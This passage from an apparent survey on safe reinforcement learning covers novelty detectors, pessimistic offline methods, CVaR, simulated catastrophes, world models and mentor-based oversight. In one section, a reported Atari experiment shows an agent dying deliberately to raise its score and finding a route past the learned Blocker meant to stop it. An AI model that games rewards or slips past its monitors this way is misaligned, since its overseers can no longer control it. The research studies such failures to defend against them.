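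Broken sensors were easy to detect, but faults in how the craft moved were much harder. Even when every movement was more than twice the correct size, the prediction-error detector took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the largest error on held-out normal data, which avoids false alarms but slows detection. The recent-patterns detector reacted to the same fault after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899.

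A prediction-error detector also needs the next state to compute its score, so it can flag an unusually slippery road only after a van has begun to slide. Density estimates and ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the agent acts, which is more useful if the first mistake may be fatal.

Mittag and colleagues stress that their figures come from one environment and one trained agent. Each fault also lasted until the end of the run, so a slow detector had hundreds of steps to flag it. *DEEDEE* (2025) reports that a detector using only two statistics performs about as well as strong, more complicated ones, perhaps because many faults disturb a run in similar ways.

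### Penalties for unfamiliar states and actions

An agent that detects an unfamiliar state still needs a rule for how to act in it. Offline reinforcement learning often relies on pessimism, the assumption that whatever the recorded data doesn't cover is bad. The methods below base their pessimism on a rule about novelty, which is simpler than the prior over worlds used by Cohen and Hutter's agent.

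Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, learn a model of the world from the record and train the agent inside it with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about that state and action. Suppose a van earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 per minute. The usual road takes 30 minutes and is worth 70. A shortcut over an unfamiliar bridge takes 10 minutes and seems to be worth 90, but the model has an uncertainty of 3 for each of the two minutes on the bridge. With $\lambda=5$ the penalty is 30, which reduces the shortcut to 60, and the van takes the usual road. With $\lambda=2$ the shortcut is worth 78, and the van crosses the bridge.

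Yu and colleagues prove that for a suitable $\lambda$, the penalised return is never higher than the true return. In one version, $u$ must be at least the total variation between the model's prediction and the truth. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100 points from any state, so $\lambda$ is $0.99\times100=99$. A 1% error in the predicted probabilities then lowers the reward by 0.99 points, almost the maximum reward for a step.

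If a catastrophe can lose 10,000 points in a single step, $\lambda$ has to be about 990,000, so the designer must know the size of the worst loss in advance. Without any data or further assumptions about a place, the only safe value of $u$ is 1, the maximum. The penalty then equals the discounted value of everything the agent could win or lose afterwards.

In practice, designers replace $u$ with a rough estimate. The original method used its models' predicted variance. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), this was an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and later work tried alternatives based on ensembles. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes ensemble disagreement as the typical choice for such methods. The difference matters on the bridge, where a model can predict a smooth crossing with very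 little variance because it has never seen a rough one.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It labels a state and action as unknown if the models in an ensemble disagree by more than a set amount. The agent then trains in an altered world with the transition rule

$$\hat P_p(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1\ \text{for}\ s'=\text{HALT}, & \text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unknown or }s=\text{HALT},\\ \hat P(s'\mid s,a), & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

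HALT is an artificial state that the agent can never leave, and reaching it brings a penalty of $\kappa$. When the bridge is above the threshold, the shortcut is worth −104 if the van reaches the bridge after 4 minutes and the total penalty is 100. When the bridge is just below the threshold, the shortcut is still worth the full 90.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their gradual penalty because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. This is sensible for a robot that can recover from a stumble, but less so if one wrong step is fatal.

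*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops the agent at the edge of the known region, but assigns a value of zero there rather than a large penalty. Whether zero deters an agent depends on its other rewards. If a van loses a point every minute and earns nothing on arrival, a value of zero would attract it to the edge.

*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, needs no model of the world. It lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the record. Let $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ be the share of recorded visits to state $s$ in which the driver chose action $a$, and let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be a set of weights that favours actions with high estimates. CQL adds

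$$\omega\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

to half the usual squared error, where $\omega$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table and we hold $\mu$ and the target fixed, the best fit is

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\omega\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose 95% of recorded vans stayed on the usual road and 5% took the bridge, with targets of 70 for the road and 90 for the bridge. If $\mu$ gives the two actions equal weight and $\omega=5$, the road's value rises to 72.4 and the bridge's falls to 45, so the van stays on the road. If no van had ever taken the bridge, the bridge's estimated value would keep falling for as long as training continued.

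CQL compares actions only in recorded states, so it discourages a van from turning onto an unknown bridge but does not directly control the value estimates for a van already on it. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of other model-free methods, and therefore penalise unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

*MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that MOPO beat earlier methods on a standard set of offline tasks and on two tasks that required behaviour absent from the recorded data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's uncertainty penalty to train real robots from recorded data. These results show that pessimism generally improves offline learning, but high returns on such tasks don't show how often it would prevent a rare catastrophe. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement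 Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function, so for a van, someone must already have decided how bad it is to fall off a bridge.

### A cautious critic for a fast car

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combines pessimism with CVaR. It trains several networks, each predicting a whole distribution of returns, then pools these distributions and chooses actions by the CVaR of the result. The pooled distribution reflects both chance, which spreads out each network's prediction, and ignorance, which makes the networks' predictions differ.

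Suppose four of five networks predict a return of 10 for a fast turn. The fifth predicts a 20% chance that the car will roll over, with a return of −90, and otherwise also 10. In the pooled distribution, a rollover has a probability of 4%. The average return is 6, so an agent that ignores risk may well take the turn. The average over the worst 10% is

$$\frac{0.04\times(-90)+0.06\times10}{0.1}=-30.$$

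If we calculated this figure for each network and then averaged, we would get only −10. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling the networks' predictions before calculating it never gives a more favourable figure, so disagreement between the networks makes the agent more cautious.

If all five networks had missed the rollover, pooling them would not have helped. RACER therefore uses an idea from CQL. Training makes predictions narrow for recorded actions and spreads them out for actions beyond the agent's current limits. Each network divides the possible returns into fixed bins. If a prediction spreads evenly over bins from −100 to 100, the average over the worst 10% is −90. Lowering the bottom bin to −10,000 makes that average about −9,500. A risk-averse agent now has a bad outcome to weigh even without a recorded crash, but the designer's choice of bins limits how bad that outcome can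 be.

RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as the predictions for higher speeds improve. Stachowicz and Levine tested it in a driving simulator, with five runs of 250,000 steps for each method.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |
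| RACER without the treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |

In simulation, the full method had the fewest rollovers and still produced faster driving than ordinary training. On a real one-tenth-scale car, it had two failures during training, compared with four for an earlier method. Neither occurred above 2 m/s, while two of the earlier method's did. These counts are too small to prove much, but they agree with the simulation results.

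The task suits this approach because danger increases with speed, and the designers knew that slow driving was safe. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that RACER needs a set of actions known to be safe and does not eliminate failures. An agent that rolls over 69 times has ample experience of rollovers, so the experiment mostly shows how to reduce a known kind of accident.

### When novelty is a good sign of danger

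All these methods give weight to outcomes missing from the record, which CVaR cannot do by itself. They do this by treating unfamiliar states as bad, and designers choose how bad through $\lambda$, $\kappa$ or the lowest bin. This works well only if unfamiliar states are more dangerous than familiar ones.

There is good reason to expect unfamiliar states to be dangerous when the record comes from competent people. Experienced drivers don't take a mountain bend at 90 km/h, because they know what would happen. The record therefore has no examples at that speed, and an agent that avoids unrecorded states benefits from the drivers' knowledge without understanding the danger. But people also leave gaps for harmless reasons. If nobody drove down a street because it was not on the way to anything, its absence from the record is not evidence that it is dangerous.

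A pessimistic agent treats unfamiliar states as dangerous even when they are harmless, so it may slow down just because the kerbs have been repainted. Suppose the agent loses 5 points by avoiding an unfamiliar road and 10,000 by having an accident there. Avoiding such roads improves its average score if more than one in 2,000 leads to an accident. For an agent that minimises CVaR at the 1% level, avoidance is worthwhile if more than one in 200,000 does. The agent can't tell from its record whether the accident rate exceeds either threshold, because the record contains no trips on unfamiliar roads.

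The opposite error, missing a hazard in a familiar state, is more dangerous. If a fleet has crossed a bridge 10,000 times, every detector in this section would give the bridge a low novelty score, even while a crack grew inside one of its beams. Extra pessimism about unfamiliar states may make such accidents more likely, because it keeps the van on the old bridge when there is a new one beside it.

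## Simulated catastrophes

A pessimistic agent gives a low value to hazards it has never seen, and a simulator can provide examples of them. A simulated van can run off the mountain bend at 90 km/h a thousand times, using only computing time, and every crash goes into its record. CVaR can then weight these losses, so the agent can learn about the danger without a real crash.

### Making the crash more common

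In the earlier example, a trip has a loss of 1 if it goes well and 10,000 if it ends in a crash, which has a probability of 0.001. A simulator that copies this probability will often produce a record with no crash, just as real driving does. Simulating more trips helps but soon takes too much computation. For an event with a probability of one in a million, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates that an estimate with a relative error of 1% takes ten billion simulations. Risk aversion increases the number of samples needed. According to the tutorial *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023), optimising CVaR takes more samples than optimising the average, by a factor that grows as $1/\alpha$.

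*Importance sampling* avoids most of this cost. The designer raises the crash probability in the simulator from its true value $p$ to a higher value $q$, then corrects for the change by weighting each trip. *FIRE* (2022), a paper on server failures in edge computing, uses the weights

$$w_{\text{crash}}=\frac{p}{q},\qquad w_{\text{no crash}}=\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $q=0.1$, a record of 1,000 simulated trips contains about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.01, so together they count as one crash. Each ordinary trip has a weight of 1.11.

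| 1,000 simulated trips | Crash probability 0.001 | Crash probability 0.1, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the record has no crash | 37% | about $10^{-46}$ |
| CVaR, worst 1% (true value 1,001): standard error | 1,000 | 95 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% (true value 10,000): average estimate | 6,323 | about 9,600 |

Without the weights, the agent would take the crash probability to be 0.1 and put both CVaRs at 10,000.

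Weighting is harder when a drive contains many chances of an accident, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a drive has 100 steps, and the simulator raises the chance of a hazard at each step from 0.001 to 0.1. On the road, about 90% of drives pass without a hazard. In the simulator, only about one in 38,000 does, and each of these gets a weight of about 34,000. Until the simulator produces one, the estimate leaves out the 90% of road drives that have no hazard. Designers therefore smooth the weights or raise the probabilities less.

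Designers also need to know which events to make more common. Frank, Mannor and Precup, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied rare events that occur independently of the agent's actions. Ciosek and Whiteson criticise an earlier method for assuming that the designer already knows which rare events matter. Their own method, OFFER, learns which simulator settings to favour, but only from those the simulator has. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) applies importance sampling to CVaR policy gradients and likewise requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the designer can change.

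The weights also contain the true probability $p$, which no simulator can supply. If the designers believe a crash is impossible and enter $p=0$, each simulated crash gets a weight of zero, and the agent's CVaR would still be 1 after a million simulated crashes.

### Hazards that someone wrote in

In a hand-built simulator, engineers write the rules for how things move and what can go wrong. Cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can collide because its programmers included collisions. Such a simulator is a good source of unsampled catastrophes, meaning those the engineers know about but the agent hasn't experienced.

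Simulating a catastrophe that the model excludes also requires someone to doubt the model. If the lorry planner's designers build a simulator from the inspection reports they trusted, its bridges won't collapse either. But an engineer who distrusts the reports can add a collapse in an afternoon.

The cleaning robot's simulated flats contain gas only if somebody thought to include it. Even then, the robot can't tell a leaking room from a safe one, because its simulated sensors match its real ones, which don't detect gas. The engineers can tell the difference because they can read the gas level in every simulated room. If they noticed that the explosions all happen in rooms with gas, they could fit a gas sensor.

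### Practising where failure is cheap

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues tested an early method of this kind, CARL, in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). The agent practises on many versions of a task in which failure doesn't matter, then faces a new version in which it does. In the driving task, a car had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. The agent practised with cars 0.05 to 0.1 units wide and was tested with cars up to 0.2 units wide.

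The agent does not know its car's width, so its predictions have to allow for a range of widths. It uses an ensemble of five networks, each predicting a distribution over the next state. Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of caution. With the first, the agent scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards, much like CVaR at the 50% level. The second requires labels for catastrophic states during practice. At each step of a plan, the agent deducts 10,000 points for every network that predicts a catastrophe with a probability above one half, compared with a bonus of 100 for completing the turn.

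Caution based on labels worked better than caution based on rewards. With the widest car, it was the only method that completed the turn. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, it earned about 1,400 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same kind of model without caution and 750 for caution based on rewards. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the hand dropped them more often with caution based on rewards than with no caution, for every size of ball.

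The practice did not always transfer. In a pole-balancing task, the practice poles were less than 0.8 units long. At 1.5 units or more, nearly every method failed in almost every attempt, and caution only delayed the fall. In a driving task, a more cautious setting, which counted any network that put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% or more, often kept the car from turning. The car then sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had not met in practice.

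The voting rule also misses collision risks that no network puts above one half. If all five networks give a step a 10% risk of collision, the plan loses no points. The experiments also used simulated worlds for both training and testing, so they don't measure how well the method would work in a real car.

### World models trained on safe endings

Many developers now train a simulator from data, since writing one by hand is slow and leaves out much of what is on a real street. Such a simulator, called a *world model*, is a network that predicts what happens next, such as the next few seconds of camera images for a planned path. The hazards it simulates come from its training data, so it can have the same gaps as the agent's own record.

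In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained simulators on a recording of a four-legged robot that trots for 200 seconds and never falls, then trained walking policies inside them. At most 0.2% of the simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in a separate physics model. The policies had learned to exploit simulator errors that worked in their favour.

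More data did not solve the problem. Singh trained new simulators on six million steps from the physics model, including random and noisy movements. One of them predicted the robot's motion up to 100 steps ahead better than the original developers' simulator, yet a proven walking policy still fell in 39% of episodes run in it. Singh attributes part of the problem to how he designed the training. The audit covers only one robot and one gait, and it uses a physics model in place of a real robot.

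The same bias affects models of traffic. Recorded drives nearly always end safely, partly because drivers brake in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 videos of real accidents. Half a second before the crash, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. In many of the other predictions, the car left its specified path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one, a van crossing the car's path vanished.

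A new model that also trained on about 6,200 clips of real crashes predicted the collision in 86% of the scenes. It predicted a collision in 8% of similar clips without a crash, and in no more than 1% of ordinary driving clips. The researchers also tested it with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. A human drove, and the models only had to choose between braking and continuing. In the 30 moments after the dummy started to cross, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista did so 30% of the time. Before the crossing, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily in three of 30 moments. The test included only six low-speed trials, but the model had never trained on images from that van.

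A hand-built simulator can supply some of the experience that real data lacks. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on millions of real driving videos and 88,000 clips from the CARLA driving simulator. Some of the clips came from an agent that chose its speed and steering at random. On unfamiliar real scenes, adding the clips reduced the model's error in following a specified path by 27%, but those paths came from competent drivers. For dangerous paths, the researchers relied on human viewers, who judged the model's videos more realistic than those of its rivals.

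In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robot world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target. A model can probably produce such failures by slightly altering movements it has seen, but a collision involves forces and damage that may be missing from its data altogether.

Waymo (2026) built a driving world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the model generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo presents this as a way to explore situations its fleet has never encountered, and its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. However, the announcement contains only demonstrations, with no measurements of how practice in these scenes changes the cars' behaviour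 on the road.

### How closely simulated failures match real ones

Learned simulators can accurately rank robot policies by how often they succeed. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model that also covers failures predicted the real success rates of six robot policies with a correlation of 0.983. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, though policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than in reality.

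The rate of unsafe behaviour transfers from simulation to reality much less well than the success rate. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on a simulated robot arm and a real one, in 12 matched settings with 30 trials each. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. With 30 trials, a violation rate of 20% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the mismatch. The physical scenes also only approximated the simulated ones. The kinds of accident did carry over. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

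World models can also be wrong about where failure begins. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took a policy that succeeds with one arrangement of objects but often fails with a slightly different one, and tested whether seven world models reproduced the drop in success. On one set of two-armed robot tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop. An agent trained in such a model could conclude that it has a wide safety margin where it has almost none.

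Simulated accidents can also be too common. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found much higher crash rates in simulated drivers trained on data than in those that follow hand-written rules. The world model with the accident videos has a similar problem, because about half of its training clips came from a collection of accidents. If one ordinary scene in 10,000 ends in a crash, a false-collision rate of 1% produces about 100 false collisions for every real one.

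### Whether the frequency matters

A defender of simulators can reply that these errors are tolerable, because a simulator only has to make a hazard representable. Once a crash has a positive probability, a risk-averse agent can weigh it, and a rough estimate may be enough.

The trip example supports this reply. Suppose a detour always brings a loss of 21, and the simulator puts the crash probability on the short road at one in 1,000. An agent that minimises CVaR at the 1% level takes the detour. This is the right choice as long as the true probability is above one in 50,000, so the simulated probability could be almost fifty times too high without changing the best decision.

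The reply is weaker when every option has a simulated hazard. Suppose the detour has a level crossing, where a train hits one car in 100,000 at a cost of 10,000. With correct weights, the CVaR is about 31 for the detour and 1,001 for the short road. But the designers may not know the true frequencies needed to set those weights. If they raise the probability of each accident to 10% for practice and leave out the weights, both roads have a CVaR of 10,000 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

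The importance of frequency also depends on when the agent has to act. When a child is already in the road, braking is right however rarely this happens, so practice in a simulator with the wrong frequencies can still teach a useful response. The evidence from driving is encouraging. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a world model detected 93% of dangerous actions in replayed human traffic, with false alarms for 10% of safe ones. A simple rule that assumes vehicles keep a constant velocity would detect 85% at the same false-alarm rate. But when no child is visible, the right speed past a row of parked cars depends on how often children run out.

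The physics has to be right in either case. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 98 metres to stop on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. If the simulator uses 0.3, the car stops in 33 metres, and the agent may learn that braking 40 metres before an obstacle is safe. On the real ice, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h. The agent practised for this hazard in the simulator but learned the wrong response. Designers can vary the friction between practice runs, as CARL's practice varied the width of the car, but the range has to include the real value.

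### Hazards that are easy to imagine

Success in a simulator can also make people too confident. Suppose engineers list 500 hazards and the car learns to handle all of them. If the 500 were a random sample of the hazards it will meet, its failure rate would be below 0.6% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But the engineers chose hazards that came to mind, and these may be the ones the car would have handled anyway. For the same reason, a billion simulated miles without a crash put an upper limit on the crash rate in the simulator, but not on the road.

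Learned world models widen the range of hazards that can be simulated, but they are biased towards hazards that people film. Tornadoes and elephants appear in many videos, whereas hardly anyone films a crack growing inside a bridge beam. Engineers also have to think of a hazard, such as a flooded street, before they can ask a model to simulate it.

Developers can check their list of simulated hazards against real events. If a fleet logs 60 incidents and six are of kinds nobody had simulated, the simulator is missing roughly a tenth of the incidents that occur on the road. The worst hazards are unlikely to be among the 60, so this check is a poor guide to whether the simulator covers them. Missing hazards can also be ordinary. The American inquiry into Waymo's cars concerned stopped school buses.

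## Human intervention, mentors and written knowledge

Engineers who forget to put stopped school buses in a simulator still know what to do when they see one. A person watching the agent can use such knowledge without listing it in advance, by stepping in when an action looks dangerous. People can also write down what they know, and a language model can turn the text into a rule or a warning for the agent.

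### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested an arrangement in which a person watches every step while an agent learns. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead. The agent also receives a large penalty, so its record contains a heavy loss for a catastrophe that never happened.

After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker takes over from the person, whose decisions it uses to learn which actions to block. Missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers chose a threshold meant to let no catastrophe through, even though it also blocks some harmless actions.

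The researchers used three Atari games and chose what counted as a catastrophe in each. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

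An early version of the Blocker did much worse in Road Runner. An agent in this game can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The scene looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is probably why the Blocker did not block the move. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

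### Why the oversight cannot stop

In another test by Saunders and colleagues, the agent still lost points for every catastrophe after the person left, but nothing blocked it from causing one. Its catastrophe rate fell and stayed low.

To find out why, they counted how often the Pong agent still attempted catastrophes while the Blocker was stopping them. Some attempts might come from randomness in the agent's choices, so they also made it always take its highest-ranked action. In another test, they switched off learning.

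| Catastrophic attempts per episode | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in choices | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the favourite action | 0.079 | 0 |

Only switching off learning reduced the attempts, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the danger, as deep Q-networks do when old crashes drop out of their memory. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of trying a catastrophic action again varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3 as training continued. A supervisor who checked the agent when this probability was low could easily have concluded that it no longer needed the Blocker.

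### What the oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend on training the Blocker as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to judge for each of those examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours.

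That figure depended on a reckless agent. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, the person would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. A cautious agent therefore takes longer to supervise, because it has few near-misses and so produces examples slowly. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

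The experiments are from 2017 and used small networks. A modern image classifier would probably need fewer than 120 examples, but that doesn't reduce $\rho$, the wait for each one.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

A person doesn't have to watch every step if the agent can tell when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell, who proved that no agent can do this safely if the right behaviour is arbitrarily complicated, also give an algorithm for simpler cases. The agent has to know in advance a class of policies that contains the mentor's. From this class it makes a finite list of candidates, each with a weight. In every round it does the following:

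1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor what to do, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this candidate would take.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is further away than a threshold, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the action.

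Suppose the chosen candidate would drive on at 50 km/h through fog. The agent drives on if the mentor has done so in nearly the same fog, but if the mentor has driven at that speed only on clear days, it asks the mentor.

A candidate that passes the distance check may still be wrong, but it is only slightly more dangerous than the right one. This follows from the similarity condition in the earlier theorem, called *local generalisation*, under which reusing the mentor's action from a situation at distance $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the risk of catastrophe.

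Let $T$ be the number of rounds and $n$ the number of features that describe a situation. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the weights keep the number of wrong choices to about $T^{1/(2n+1)}$, and the threshold keeps the added risk of each to about $L\,T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Multiplying the two gives a total added risk of about

$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+1)},$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows. With one feature, $L=1$ and a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 wrong choices. Each adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of 1%, and the agent asks for help in about 10% of rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the total risk falls to 0.01% and the share of rounds with a question to 1%.

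Total risk is lower when more rounds are planned, because the designer sets the threshold according to the planned length, making an agent that will run for longer stricter from the first round. Within any one run, the risk still adds up from round to round.

A low average risk per round would not be enough, because an agent with an average risk of one in 1,000 has only about an $e^{-1000}$ chance of surviving a million rounds.

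The guarantee holds if the class of possible mentor policies has a finite *VC dimension* and the situations don't cluster too tightly. The VC dimension is a common measure of a class's complexity when there are two actions. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the rules "brake if the obstacle is nearer than $d$ metres", for all values of $d$, have a VC dimension of 1, because with two obstacles, no such rule brakes for the far one but not for the near one. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the theorem requires a stricter condition, which even these braking rules fail. In the worlds of the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows without limit.

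The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes a risk or a loss, so it behaves the same way whatever the catastrophe is. The guarantee therefore covers hazards that are missing from the agent's record and that it cannot name, provided that the mentor avoids them and similar situations are similarly dangerous.

### Earning rewards where mistakes are permanent

In the 2025 paper that contains the Heaven or Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that must also collect rewards in a world without resets.

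Their proof splits the agent's regret into two parts. One part comes from ending up in worse states than the mentor, and the other from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states. An action that leads somewhere worse can cost up to 1 point in every remaining step, so the first part is at most $T$ times the total added risk. With the settings they use here, that risk shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the regret therefore grows as

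$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The number of questions grows at the same rate. Both grow sublinearly but depend heavily on the number of features. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures only indicate the scale. The third column gives both the regret per step, as a share of the maximum reward, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question.

| Features | Exponent | Share after a million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
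|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

The agent needs a stored answer near every situation it may meet, and each extra feature multiplies the number of answers it needs, as with density estimates. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound, for worlds in which every mistake is recoverable, has the same exponent. The slow rate therefore seems to come from the number of features rather than the permanence of mistakes. They expect a starting set of demonstrations to help a great deal. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because listing the candidate policies takes too much computation.

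### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* avoids this dependence on features by using a list of possible worlds instead of a distance. Each hypothesis on the list pairs a world with a way the advisor might behave there. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps, then draws again.

Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking it under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

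Suppose the agent wants to take a mountain road and has three hypotheses left. The advisor sometimes takes that road under two of them and never takes it under the third, so the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. The third hypothesis is refuted if the advisor takes the mountain road, and the other two gradually lose weight if the advisor keeps choosing the valley.

Kosoy measures the length of a run by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound on regret grows as the 3/4 power of this length, and the bound on the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. If we again leave out the other factors, an agent in a run of 100 million steps would lose at most about 1% of the possible reward and delegate at most about 100 times. Those factors can be large. For example, both bounds grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 times as many hypotheses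 makes the bounds about 1,000 times as large.

Kosoy's agent can also outperform its advisor, who needs only a small chance of taking the best action in each state. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. To get the stronger result, Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true world. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so misleading early data could remove the true one. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a mentor and a set of hypotheses too, but it plans for the worst world that is still plausible.

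### A safe mentor, a useful distance and a quick answer

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the help. Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a bad mentor can easily have low regret. If the mentor has one fatal accident in 100,000 trips, its chance of surviving a million trips is about 0.005%. An agent that is certain to crash on its first trip then has a regret of at most 0.005%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge this, and suggest that it may be better not to use an agent in applications where nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor.

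The agent's measure of distance must also reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat a 3.1 mm spot as very different from a 3 mm one. They liken measuring such distances exactly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. A familiar bridge with a growing crack would pass the distance check, just as it passes novelty detectors.

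The theorem also requires the mentor to act on the same information as the agent. An inspector who can smell gas would clean one kitchen and skip another that looks the same to the cleaning robot. No policy based on the robot's observations matches the inspector's behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the robot needs this kind of mentor.

A human overseer also has to respond in time. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down so that a person could keep up. Their overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. They suggest that an agent could hold back a doubtful action until a person has reviewed it, which would work for deleting a file but would be too slow for swerving around a child.

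The catastrophes in their games were also easy to prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is often different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent a catastrophe like that, a supervisor has to be good at the task as well as alert.

Even rare questions add up in a large fleet. If 10,000 cars each make one decision per second and refer 1% of those decisions to a person, the fleet sends 100 questions per second. If each answer takes 0.8 seconds, 80 people would have to answer without a break.

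### How people judge rare events

People who help an agent have their own way of learning about danger. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making one choice for real money.

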